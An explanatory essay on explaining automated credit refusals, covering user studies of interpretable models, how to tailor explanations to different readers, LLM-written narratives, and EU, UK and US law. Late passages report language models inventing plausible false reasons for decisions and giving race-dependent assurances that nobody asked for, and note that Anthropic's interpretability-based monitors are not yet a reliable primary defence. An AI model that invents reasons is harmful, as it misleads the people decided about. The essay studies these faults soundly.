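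In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's first experiment, people who saw the two weights were slightly more confident that the model was right, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment. Lage and colleagues found that people rated rules as easier to use when they could answer quickly, but participants earned more per hour by finishing sooner, which may be why they liked the quick questions.

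Feeling confused may be more informative than feeling confident. Bell and colleagues' participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the forests, and they gave high confusion ratings about a third of the time. In the school survey, participants who felt confused were much worse at predicting the output, except when they had seen the forest without SHAP values. The researchers think extra information overloaded them. They may also have felt confused because they were failing at the task.

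### Whether simple models are self-explanatory

A self-explanatory model is one that its audience can understand without further explanation. Tests of prediction and "what if" questions are directly relevant, because people who understand a model should be able to say what it does and what it would do in a slightly different case. Noticing errors is a separate ability. Ana could understand that the bank refuses everyone with debts above 40% of income without knowing whether that limit is sensible. Her feeling that she understands the model is evidence that she does only if it goes with being right about what the model does.

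For lay people, the results on prediction are encouraging if the model is very short, but the results on "what if" questions are much less so. Only one experiment here scored answers to such questions against an original model, and its success rates on the wine data were below 50%.

Even the encouraging results come from people who had help. Lage and colleagues gave a tutorial on each task, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues described the visible models in plain English before showing the weights. Rawshan and colleagues gave a tutorial and three screening questions, then excluded 300 people based on their answers and kept 340. Some of those excluded may have been rushing to get paid, as Lage and colleagues suspected of many of the people they excluded. But Ana got no tutorial with her printout, and a bank can't exclude customers who misread its letter.

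These experiments tested simple models together with instructions, so they can't show that the public would understand such a model without them. They do suggest that a few minutes of instruction is enough for many people to follow a small decision tree or a two-factor sum.

An "expert" may be someone who knows the subject or someone who knows about models. Bell and colleagues' teachers knew about students but not necessarily about decision trees, and the trees confused many of them. The finance staff in *How Simple Can It Get?* had no trouble with short rules about loans, though they answered only an easy question. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists knew about models, but they had to interpret several charts of a fairly complicated one, which is harder than reading three rules on a page. Lundberg and Lee's claim that a simple model is its own best explanation may well be true for a data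 scientist reading the bank's tree, and none of these results contradicts it.

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. However, one participant with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in charts with the factors' names rearranged.

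## How explanations are fitted to their intended users

People often did better with simple models when they had help, such as a tutorial or a note that an apartment was unusual. A bank can plan such help in advance and vary it for different readers. Choosing the content and form of an explanation to suit its audience is usually called tailoring.

### From a question to a tested answer

Tailoring takes six steps:

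1. Identify the audience and its question.
2. Choose the content that answers the question.
3. Choose a form that the audience can read.
4. State the limits of the answer.
5. Allow follow-up questions.
6. Test whether the audience now understands.

Explainers can easily misidentify the user's question because they have their own purposes. Martens and colleagues list five reasons for explaining an AI system: to get people to adopt it, to justify single decisions, to expose faulty reasoning, to improve the model, and to help people learn over the long term. Ana wants to know how she could get a loan, while the bank may mostly want her to accept the refusal. A soothing letter would suit the bank but leave her question unanswered, so whoever drafts it should start with the question she would ask.

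The main choice about an explanation's content is whether to take it from the surrogate or the original model. The bank's tree may be enough for a question about applicants in general, where an approximate answer is acceptable, but a question about one decision usually needs an exact answer, so someone has to query the original model. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a function that takes a type of user and the properties that user wants, and suggests an explanation method. This helps with choosing a method, but a search for counterfactuals can return several true answers, and someone still has to decide which ones Ana needs.

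An explanation should take a form its audience already knows how to read. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical details alone don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. It also reports that tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the ones they normally worked with. Instructions for reading an explanation can help, but the paper warns that they add more bias, presumably because whoever writes them decides what the reader looks at first.

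A statement of limits tells readers where the answer stops being true. It should include the fidelity for people like the reader if the explanation is a tree, or the assumption that nothing else changes if it is a counterfactual. The bank will still sometimes misjudge what a reader wanted to know, so follow-up questions matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that static explanations still predominate.

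For the test, Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme that separates people's satisfaction with an explanation from their mental models and their performance. The bank could show a letter like Ana's to 20 customers, ask them what the model would do after various changes to the application, and score their answers against the original model. At least one change should be one the letter doesn't mention. If 16 of the 20 answer such a question correctly, the true share among all customers could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, so the bank would need more people to be confident. It would also need a comparison group without the letter, since some people will guess correctly.

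### Four readers of one refusal

Suppose that Ana, a credit officer, an auditor and a developer all want to understand the refusal of Ana's loan.

Ana's question is what she would have to change. The developer can answer it with a counterfactual search on the original model. Hashemi and colleagues describe a version, from Ustun and co-authors, that considers only feasible changes:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = 1 and a in A(x)

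Here x is Ana's application, a is a change to it, f(x + a) = 1 means the model approves the changed application, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make, which doesn't include erasing her missed payments. The cost of a change is the largest shift it makes in her rank among applicants on any one input.

Suppose the model would approve her despite the missed payments if her debts were 25% of her income, or if she asked for half as much money. The first change would take her from the 80th percentile of applicants to the 45th for debt, a cost of 0.35. The second would take her from the 75th percentile to the 35th for loan size, a cost of 0.40. The search therefore returns the change in debts. But Ana's rank among other applicants is a poor guide to what is hard for her, and she may be quite happy to borrow less, so the bank should tell her about both. It could write:

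> Our automated system refused your application. It would have approved you if you had no missed payments. It would also approve you if your debts were 25% of your income, or if you asked for half the amount. Cutting your debts to 39% of your income would not be enough. We got these answers by rerunning your application with each change and everything else kept the same. We may update the system before you apply again. You can phone us to ask about other changes.

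The bank cites her debts as well as her missed payments, because the model would approve her despite the missed payments if her debts were low enough. It doesn't explain why people who miss payments are a bad risk, which no query to the model could show.

The credit officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand, and then talk to Ana about it. Martens and colleagues imagine an officer who receives SHAP values for 20 factors and can't make sense of them. The officer believes income is the only reason for the rejection, distrusts the model and ignores it, although it would have improved the bank's lending. A shorter screen would probably work better. It would have Ana's letter, the two or three inputs that most affected her result, and a way to rerun her application while she is on the phone. The tree gives a rough answer when customers ask how the bank usually treats heavy debts, but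 the officer should also see its fidelity for each group, since it is a poor guide for self-employed applicants. The officer also needs the bank's records of how often similar borrowers repaid, because none of this shows whether refusing Ana is a good decision.

An auditor checks whether the bank treats applicants fairly and tells them the truth. The debt tree gives a quick picture of the system, but the payments tree has the same fidelity, which is a reason not to rely on that picture too much. Access to the original model is most important, because it lets the auditor repeat the queries behind Ana's letter and change her sex or postcode, if the model uses them, to see whether the decision changes. The bank should also hand over the counterfactuals it found but didn't send to Ana.

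The developer wants to know whether the model has learned something it shouldn't have. The surrogate's poor match for self-employed applicants suggests where to look. The model might handle irregular incomes sensibly, or it might have picked up a fault in the data, and the developer has to test it to find out. Developers don't need a plainly worded letter for their own work, but they should probably read a sample of the letters because they are well placed to catch false claims.

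| Reader | From the surrogate | From the original model | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing | Three changes that would lead to approval and one that wouldn't | The trees, SHAP values and fidelity scores |
| Credit officer | The debt tree, with its fidelity for each group | Ana's results and a tool for rerunning her application | How the analyst fitted the tree |
| Auditor | Both trees and their mismatched cases | Freedom to run any query, and the unsent counterfactuals | Advice on getting a loan |
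| Developer | Both trees, as leads to follow up | The model itself, its training data and SHAP values | Plain-language wording |

### What finance staff report

Companies in finance already do some of this. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who work with AI in the industry. One, who certifies AI systems, described a similar range of explanations. The end user gets something like "no, because your balance is too low", and the explanation becomes more technical as developers or auditors trace the decision back through earlier steps.

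Another interviewee had built a credit-scoring model at a bank and shown SHAP plots to the business team. "The business would not understand it," the developer recalled. "They were so used to the regression coefficients." So the developer sorted the factors by hand into those with linear, inverse or more complex effects, which matched the way the team already thought.

These interviews are good evidence that a form of explanation suited to data scientists can fail with their colleagues, but much weaker evidence that the replacement worked. Evite and colleagues did not test the team's understanding or satisfaction, and had only the developer's account of what happened.

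### Letting readers choose what to read

A bank can also let readers do some of the tailoring themselves. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's idea that explaining means answering someone's question to make them understand. Because newcomers may not know what to ask, Sovrano and Vitali built a tool that prepares answers to very general questions in advance: why, what for, how, who, where, when and what.

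They tested it on a copy of an IBM demonstration in which a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a customer called John. Some participants saw a static page with a standard explanation of what had put John outside the acceptable range. Others saw the same page with clickable terms. Clicking a term opened an overview that a program had compiled from about 60 web pages on credit scores and IBM's software. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let people with the static page search the web.

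The 97 participants whose answers counted took a seven-question test. Those with the interactive page did better than those with the static page, a modest but statistically significant gain (one-sided p = 0.036). The reported statistic implies that a randomly chosen user of the interactive page would outscore a randomly chosen user of the static page about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The typical user of the interactive page also took about two minutes longer, although this difference wasn't significant.

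Satisfaction was slightly lower with the interactive page, though not significantly so, and people found that page more cumbersome. Sovrano and Vitali suggest that learning takes effort and that paid participants would rather finish quickly. If they had measured only satisfaction, they would have had no reason to prefer the interactive page, even though it taught people more.

The experiment did measure understanding, but mostly of credit terms and hardly at all of the model's reasoning. The questions included what a credit inquiry is, whether "hard" or "soft" inquiries affect a score, and how an account becomes delinquent. One asked what the system had decided about John, but none asked why it had refused him or what would have changed the result. Ana might well need to know what "delinquent" means before she can follow her letter, but that wouldn't tell her whether to pay down her debts.

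### Turning numbers into stories

Writing to every applicant by hand would be slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Typically, a program calculates SHAP values for a decision and passes the most important ones and the applicant's details to a language model, which writes a few paragraphs.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested whether lay readers understand the result. They asked 68 people to imagine working in a bank and answer questions about a credit model's decisions, sometimes using a SHAP plot and sometimes using a story written by GPT-4.

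| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Judge how changes to two factors would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that fits the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant. Part of the large gain on the first may have come from telling GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, since reading one makes it easier to pick the right summary afterward. The 16-point gain on the "what if" task is more impressive, because that task is closer to what Ana needs. Still, about a third of answers were wrong even with a story, and a SHAP plot is a weak baseline for lay readers. The researchers didn't compare the stories with a short tree or a counterfactual.

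In a survey, opinions of the stories differed by audience. Among lay people, 79.7% felt more confident in their understanding with a story. Only 38.9% of data scientists said the same about their own use, although 91.7% thought that stories would help a general audience. Five data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. The paper's sample story does make a wrong assumption. It places a rejected applicant in "their own house" when the data show that he rents, an error that a reader with only the story couldn't have noticed.

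Later systems write a separate version for each audience. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) introduced XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. Each case starts with a fixed record of the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values. One language model plans what to tell the audience, another writes the text, and a third reviews it and can send it back twice.

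Three other language models read the finished texts with the labels removed and matched every one to its intended audience. This shows that the versions are distinct, but not that anyone understands them. The human evaluation involved 15 people, five per audience, with lay people standing in for patients. Participants rated statements such as "I understood the factors influencing the model prediction" from 1 to 5. Clinicians rated that statement 4.7, lay people 4.2 and data scientists 3.9. Musicco and colleagues call these results preliminary. Nobody checked whether the readers had understood the factors, and each group rated only its own version, so the ratings can't show that tailoring helped.

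*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has a similar limit. Ten novices and ten experts tried explanations in a program for people who don't write code. The study's stated aims were to assess the interface's usability and users' satisfaction. Neither measure can show which group understood the model, or whether the two groups needed different explanations.

### Explanations that persuade

A well-written explanation may also make people agree with a model when they shouldn't. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was right in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation the model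 had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the prediction significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. But none of the explanations made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came in cases where the prediction was wrong, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. The extremely persuasive texts didn't raise agreement further and seem to have put some people off.

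GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, not those of a separate model, and Marusich and colleagues measured decisions, not understanding. Still, their result suggests that plain, fluent paragraphs on the credit officer's screen might be enough to make officers accept bad refusals along with good ones, even if the bank doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

### Stories that conflict

Different audiences may also receive inconsistent explanations. XstrAI's texts for patients are reordered to put factors that a patient could change, such as body mass index, higher and factors such as age lower. Musicco and colleagues defend this as a way to help patients act. It may help, but a patient who assumes that the first factor mattered most will be misled.

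The same could happen at the bank. Suppose Ana's letter lists her debts first because she can reduce them, while the credit officer's screen lists her missed payments first because they have the larger SHAP value. When she phones, each may think the other is misinformed. Both lists are accurate, and the bank could avoid the confusion by adding a line to the letter such as "This list starts with the things you can change."

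Simplifying a text for lay readers can also make it less accurate. XstrAI's versions for clinicians and data scientists correctly described virtually every factor as raising or lowering the predicted risk, while its versions for patients did so for about 70% of factors. Some of the other 30% may be omissions rather than errors, because the researchers' similar score for numbers falls to zero when a text leaves the numbers out. But a single language model told only to write for a patient scored 99%, so plain language doesn't have to lose this information.

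### Reasons the model never had

The most serious problem is that explanations can give false reasons. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. They gave each language model the three factors with the largest SHAP values and told it to write for the person concerned.

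The most common error was a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, never described these factors correctly, apparently because they sound like reasons for a refusal. Across all four data sets, the two smallest models presented more than half of the favourable factors as reasons for the unfavourable decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, did so for 3%.

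Sometimes none of the three factors supported the decision, and the language model made up a reason. Two models wrote about past difficulties in letters to students who had never failed a class. A person who got such a letter might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Better language models reduce this kind of error but don't remove every difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailored its explanations of law school rejections by race without being asked to. It assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so these assurances left less room for other content. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it wasn't.

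Van den Bulck and colleagues found that hiding race, sex and similar details mostly removed differences of this sort. But it made one small model invent more facts about women and young employees, so hiding the details alone isn't enough. They compared the texts with the SHAP values but didn't test them on human readers, so how much these faults mislead people is unknown.

Some instructions may encourage a language model to invent causes. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tells the model to "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. XstrAI's instructions restrict causal claims, which seems wiser, because SHAP values contain no mechanism by which debts lead to default. A language model that has to supply one will probably draw on common beliefs about debt.

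A program can compare the numbers and directions in a story with the SHAP values, but it can't check assumptions the language model has added, as *How good is my story?* (2024) notes. As a substitute, the paper explores perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. I doubt this helps much in detecting false reasons, since a common prejudice can be very predictable.

### Seven faults and some safeguards

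In their warning about explanations of AI, Martens and colleagues name seven ways in which an explanation can be bad. Applied to Ana's refusal, they are:

- Unfaithful: the explanation doesn't match the model. The bank cites her employment history, which the model doesn't use.
- Irrelevant: it doesn't suit the reader's needs or has the wrong amount of detail. The bank lists every input, including those that made no difference.
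- Unstable: the same method gives different results for the same decision. Two SHAP runs with different random samples pick out different factors.
- Incoherent: it is too complex for the reader, or clashes with what the reader believes without showing why. The bank sends Ana raw SHAP values.
- Revealing: it exposes personal or commercial information. Ana's letter does this slightly, by showing that debts of 25% are low enough.
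- Unnecessary: the reader has no use for it, because one changed figure would have answered her.
- Cherry-picked: the bank chooses the evidence that suits it and leaves out, say, the effect of her sex.

Tailoring works well against irrelevant, incoherent and unnecessary explanations. It doesn't make explanations more stable, and it can make them less faithful and more selective, because rewriting them can introduce errors or leave out something awkward. This is the best argument for the printed tree, which would at least be the same for everybody.

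The bank can keep some of that consistency by writing every version from one record of checked claims, as XstrAI does with its fixed record of each case. A version may omit claims but not add any. If the claims in the record are all true, no two versions can contradict each other, although their emphasis can still mislead. The record for Ana's case would contain the results of queries to the original model, and it would include any claim from the tree only as a claim about the tree.

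To guard against cherry-picking, the bank should set a rule before it sees the case, such as always reporting the two easiest feasible changes. It should also log the counterfactuals it didn't send, so that an auditor can look for a pattern. To address instability, an analyst can run SHAP several times and drop any factor that appears only in some runs.

A second language model can review the first one's text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), the writing model gets separate feedback on faithfulness and on coherence, which should make it harder for a fluent but inaccurate text to pass. XstrAI's reviewer caught a text for a patient that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a stroke prediction, when it had counted against that prediction. The low score for patients' texts suggests that such a reviewer misses some errors, so the bank would still need people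 to check samples. One of the finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed also stressed constant manual checking.

Engineers who study language models face a similar problem. In a December 2026 update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reported progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors of its models in production on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The text is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but an engineer still has to check whether it describes the model accurately.

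Martens and colleagues write that people who receive explanations currently have to judge the quality for themselves. They favour proposals that would make the developers of explanation methods disclose the risks to regulators in advance, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the bank's good intentions. This would help Ana more than most advice to read her letter carefully, because she can't query the model and has no other letters to compare hers with.

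## What the law accepts as an explanation of an automated decision

Laws in the EU and the US require lenders such as Ana's bank to explain certain refusals, and courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as an explanation. The EU's highest court has ruled that giving someone a complex formula does not count as one.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the data that organisations hold about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

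The right mainly concerns decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

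The official translations differ in their word for "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. In a 2025 case about a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary.

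### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

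Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. CK challenged that decision before a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose to her. The expert said CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. This would have come close to giving her the model itself. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check the company's explanation.

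The information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false, and worried that other companies could also give false accounts if nobody could verify them.

It referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. Sending her an algorithm or another complex formula is not enough, nor is describing every step in detail, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let her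 contest the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and most of the letter the bank could write to Ana takes this form.

Mittelstadt and colleagues said that people need more than the materials for an explanation, and the law requires more too. Erasmus and colleagues would call a full list of a network's weights an explanation even if nobody could follow it, but a bank that sent Ana such a list would not meet its duty under the GDPR. However, the Court objected to complexity, and the bank's tree has only three rules. If the bank made its decisions with that tree, sending it to Ana might well be enough. The judgment is therefore compatible with Lundberg and Lee's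 claim that a simple model is its own best explanation.

A surrogate is harder to defend because it is not the procedure the bank "actually applied". The Court of Justice came closest to this problem when it discussed the "equal weighting". It said that if the real assessment had worked differently, the company would have to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it gave CK. A bank that sent Ana the debt tree as an account of its model would be in a similar position. But nobody asked the Court about surrogates, and a bank could argue that a close imitation describes the "principles" even if it doesn't reproduce the procedure.

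### Trade secrets and who gets to check

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person should see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. According to the GDPR's preamble, the person should not be refused information altogether.

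An official may therefore see a formula that CK never sees. This resembles the arrangement suggested for Ana's bank, where the auditor can query the model and Ana gets a letter.

The Court only partly addressed the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. It confirmed that CK can check whether her personal data are correct, but did not say that she must receive enough information to test the explanation itself. If a company gives a false explanation and does not claim trade secrets, she may have to persuade an authority or a court to investigate.

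### The AI Act's two audiences

If a credit officer reviews the model's recommendation before the bank refuses Ana, the decision may no longer be solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. Many lawyers held this view when a human genuinely examined each case, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the right's coverage by holding that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it.

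Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, sort job applications or decide on public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

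Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers in principle any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, because the article would otherwise add nothing to the GDPR. Their argument is persuasive, but Wendehorst is not neutral, since proposals in an earlier opinion by Wendehorst led at least indirectly to the article. Banks could argue for a narrower reading because the Act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

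Article 13 is for a different audience, the deployers of high-risk systems. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the provider doesn't have to answer the people affected. If a bank buys a model, the provider gives the bank the material for an explanation, and the bank then has to explain the decision to Ana.

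The two articles apply from different dates. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for systems such as credit scoring as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Article 13 is among the postponed provisions, so providers of these systems don't yet have to comply with it. A system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

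Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended text, which does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the term "high-risk", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that its model isn't legally high-risk until December 2027. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a list in the Act's annex that includes credit scoring, and that legislators could have postponed the article but did not. The amended list of dates doesn't resolve this, so for now the GDPR gives her the safer claim.

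If Ana's reading is correct, banks may already owe people explanations of systems the banks bought, while Article 13 does not require the providers to help. A bank in that position might be tempted to fit a surrogate model.

### British guidance on surrogates

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives advice on surrogate models in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data behind it, its fairness, the system's safety and performance, and its impact. A surrogate can help mainly with the first. Ana might also want to know whom to contact for a review, which she could not learn from a model of the bank's decisions.

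The ICO's *Annexe 3* (April 2024 version) lists surrogates among "supplementary" strategies. It recommends them for diagnosing and improving a model and for exposing bias, which are tasks for a developer or an auditor. It warns that they often miss complicated interactions between factors, and describes a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" between a surrogate that people can understand and one that captures how the original works. It suggests using R² to measure how well the surrogate matches the original. R² is a reasonable first check, but like any average it can hide a poor match for a group such as the self-employed.

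The ICO is also cautious about counterfactuals. It considers them useful for loans, where people can change some of the inputs, but notes that the choice among many possible counterfactuals can seem arbitrary. Counterfactuals may also leave harmful patterns in the model undiscovered, so the ICO advises combining them with other methods.

The 2024 text is advice, not a ruling that a surrogate satisfies anyone's legal rights. Parliament has since changed the UK's rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a bank shouldn't treat the text as current law.

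### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less explanation than the GDPR but is more specific about the reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give refused applicants a statement of the specific principal reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

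The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, also publishes official interpretations of it. In August 2026 these still required the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. In the CFPB's example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The agency adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

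A lawful notice to Ana could therefore list only "missed payments" and "debts in relation to income". She would learn which factors counted against her, but not that the bank would approve her if her debts were 25% of her income.

CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied the rule to opaque models. Lenders could not use an algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and they could not defend themselves by saying they did not understand their own model. In an endnote on methods such as surrogates and SHAP, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

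The CFPB withdrew this circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The withdrawal removed the agency's commentary on opaque models but did not change the duty in the Act and Regulation B.

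The agency has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not statements of reasons. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that, under a new circular of 5 May 2026, lenders who use machine learning are fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. If the trade publication is right, the agency has restored the main point of the 2022 circular.

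### Whether a surrogate's reasons are the true ones

The binding rules are fairly clear about who owes information to whom.

| Rule | Who informs whom | What they must communicate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation informs the person | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider informs the deployer | How to interpret and use the system's output | Starts in December 2027 for credit scoring |
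| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer informs the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on a plain reading, but its effect is uncertain |
| Regulation B | The lender informs the applicant | The specific principal reasons | Applies |

The Court's judgment and the US interpretations are less clear about reasons taken from a surrogate. Both use the word "actually", which seems to exclude any factor that the original model never used. On that reading, if a surrogate used Ana's postcode and the model didn't, the bank could not lawfully give her postcode as the reason.

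The debt tree has a different fault. The model does use debts, so a US notice based on that tree would give a real factor, but it would leave out her missed payments, which added more to the model's estimate. The US interpretations forbid lenders to omit a principal reason, so the notice would probably be unlawful. A notice based on the payments tree would include her missed payments but leave out her debts.

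Suppose the analyst fits a better tree that uses both factors but puts the debt limit for people with missed payments at 35%, when the model's real limit is 25%. A US notice based on this tree could be accurate and lawful, since it would name the two factors without giving any limits. But if an EU bank used the same tree to tell Ana what would have changed the result, it would wrongly tell her that debts of 30% were low enough.

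None of these rules sets a minimum fidelity. The withdrawn US endnote came closest by requiring lenders to validate their approximations, but it gave no figure either. For a decision about one person, a bank can avoid the problem by rerunning the original model.

It can't do that for the general information that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require before anyone has been refused, because there is no individual case to rerun. There is a stronger case for using a short tree there, provided the bank says that the tree only imitates its system and warns self-employed people that it is often wrong about them. It is still unclear whether such a notice would meet the Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".
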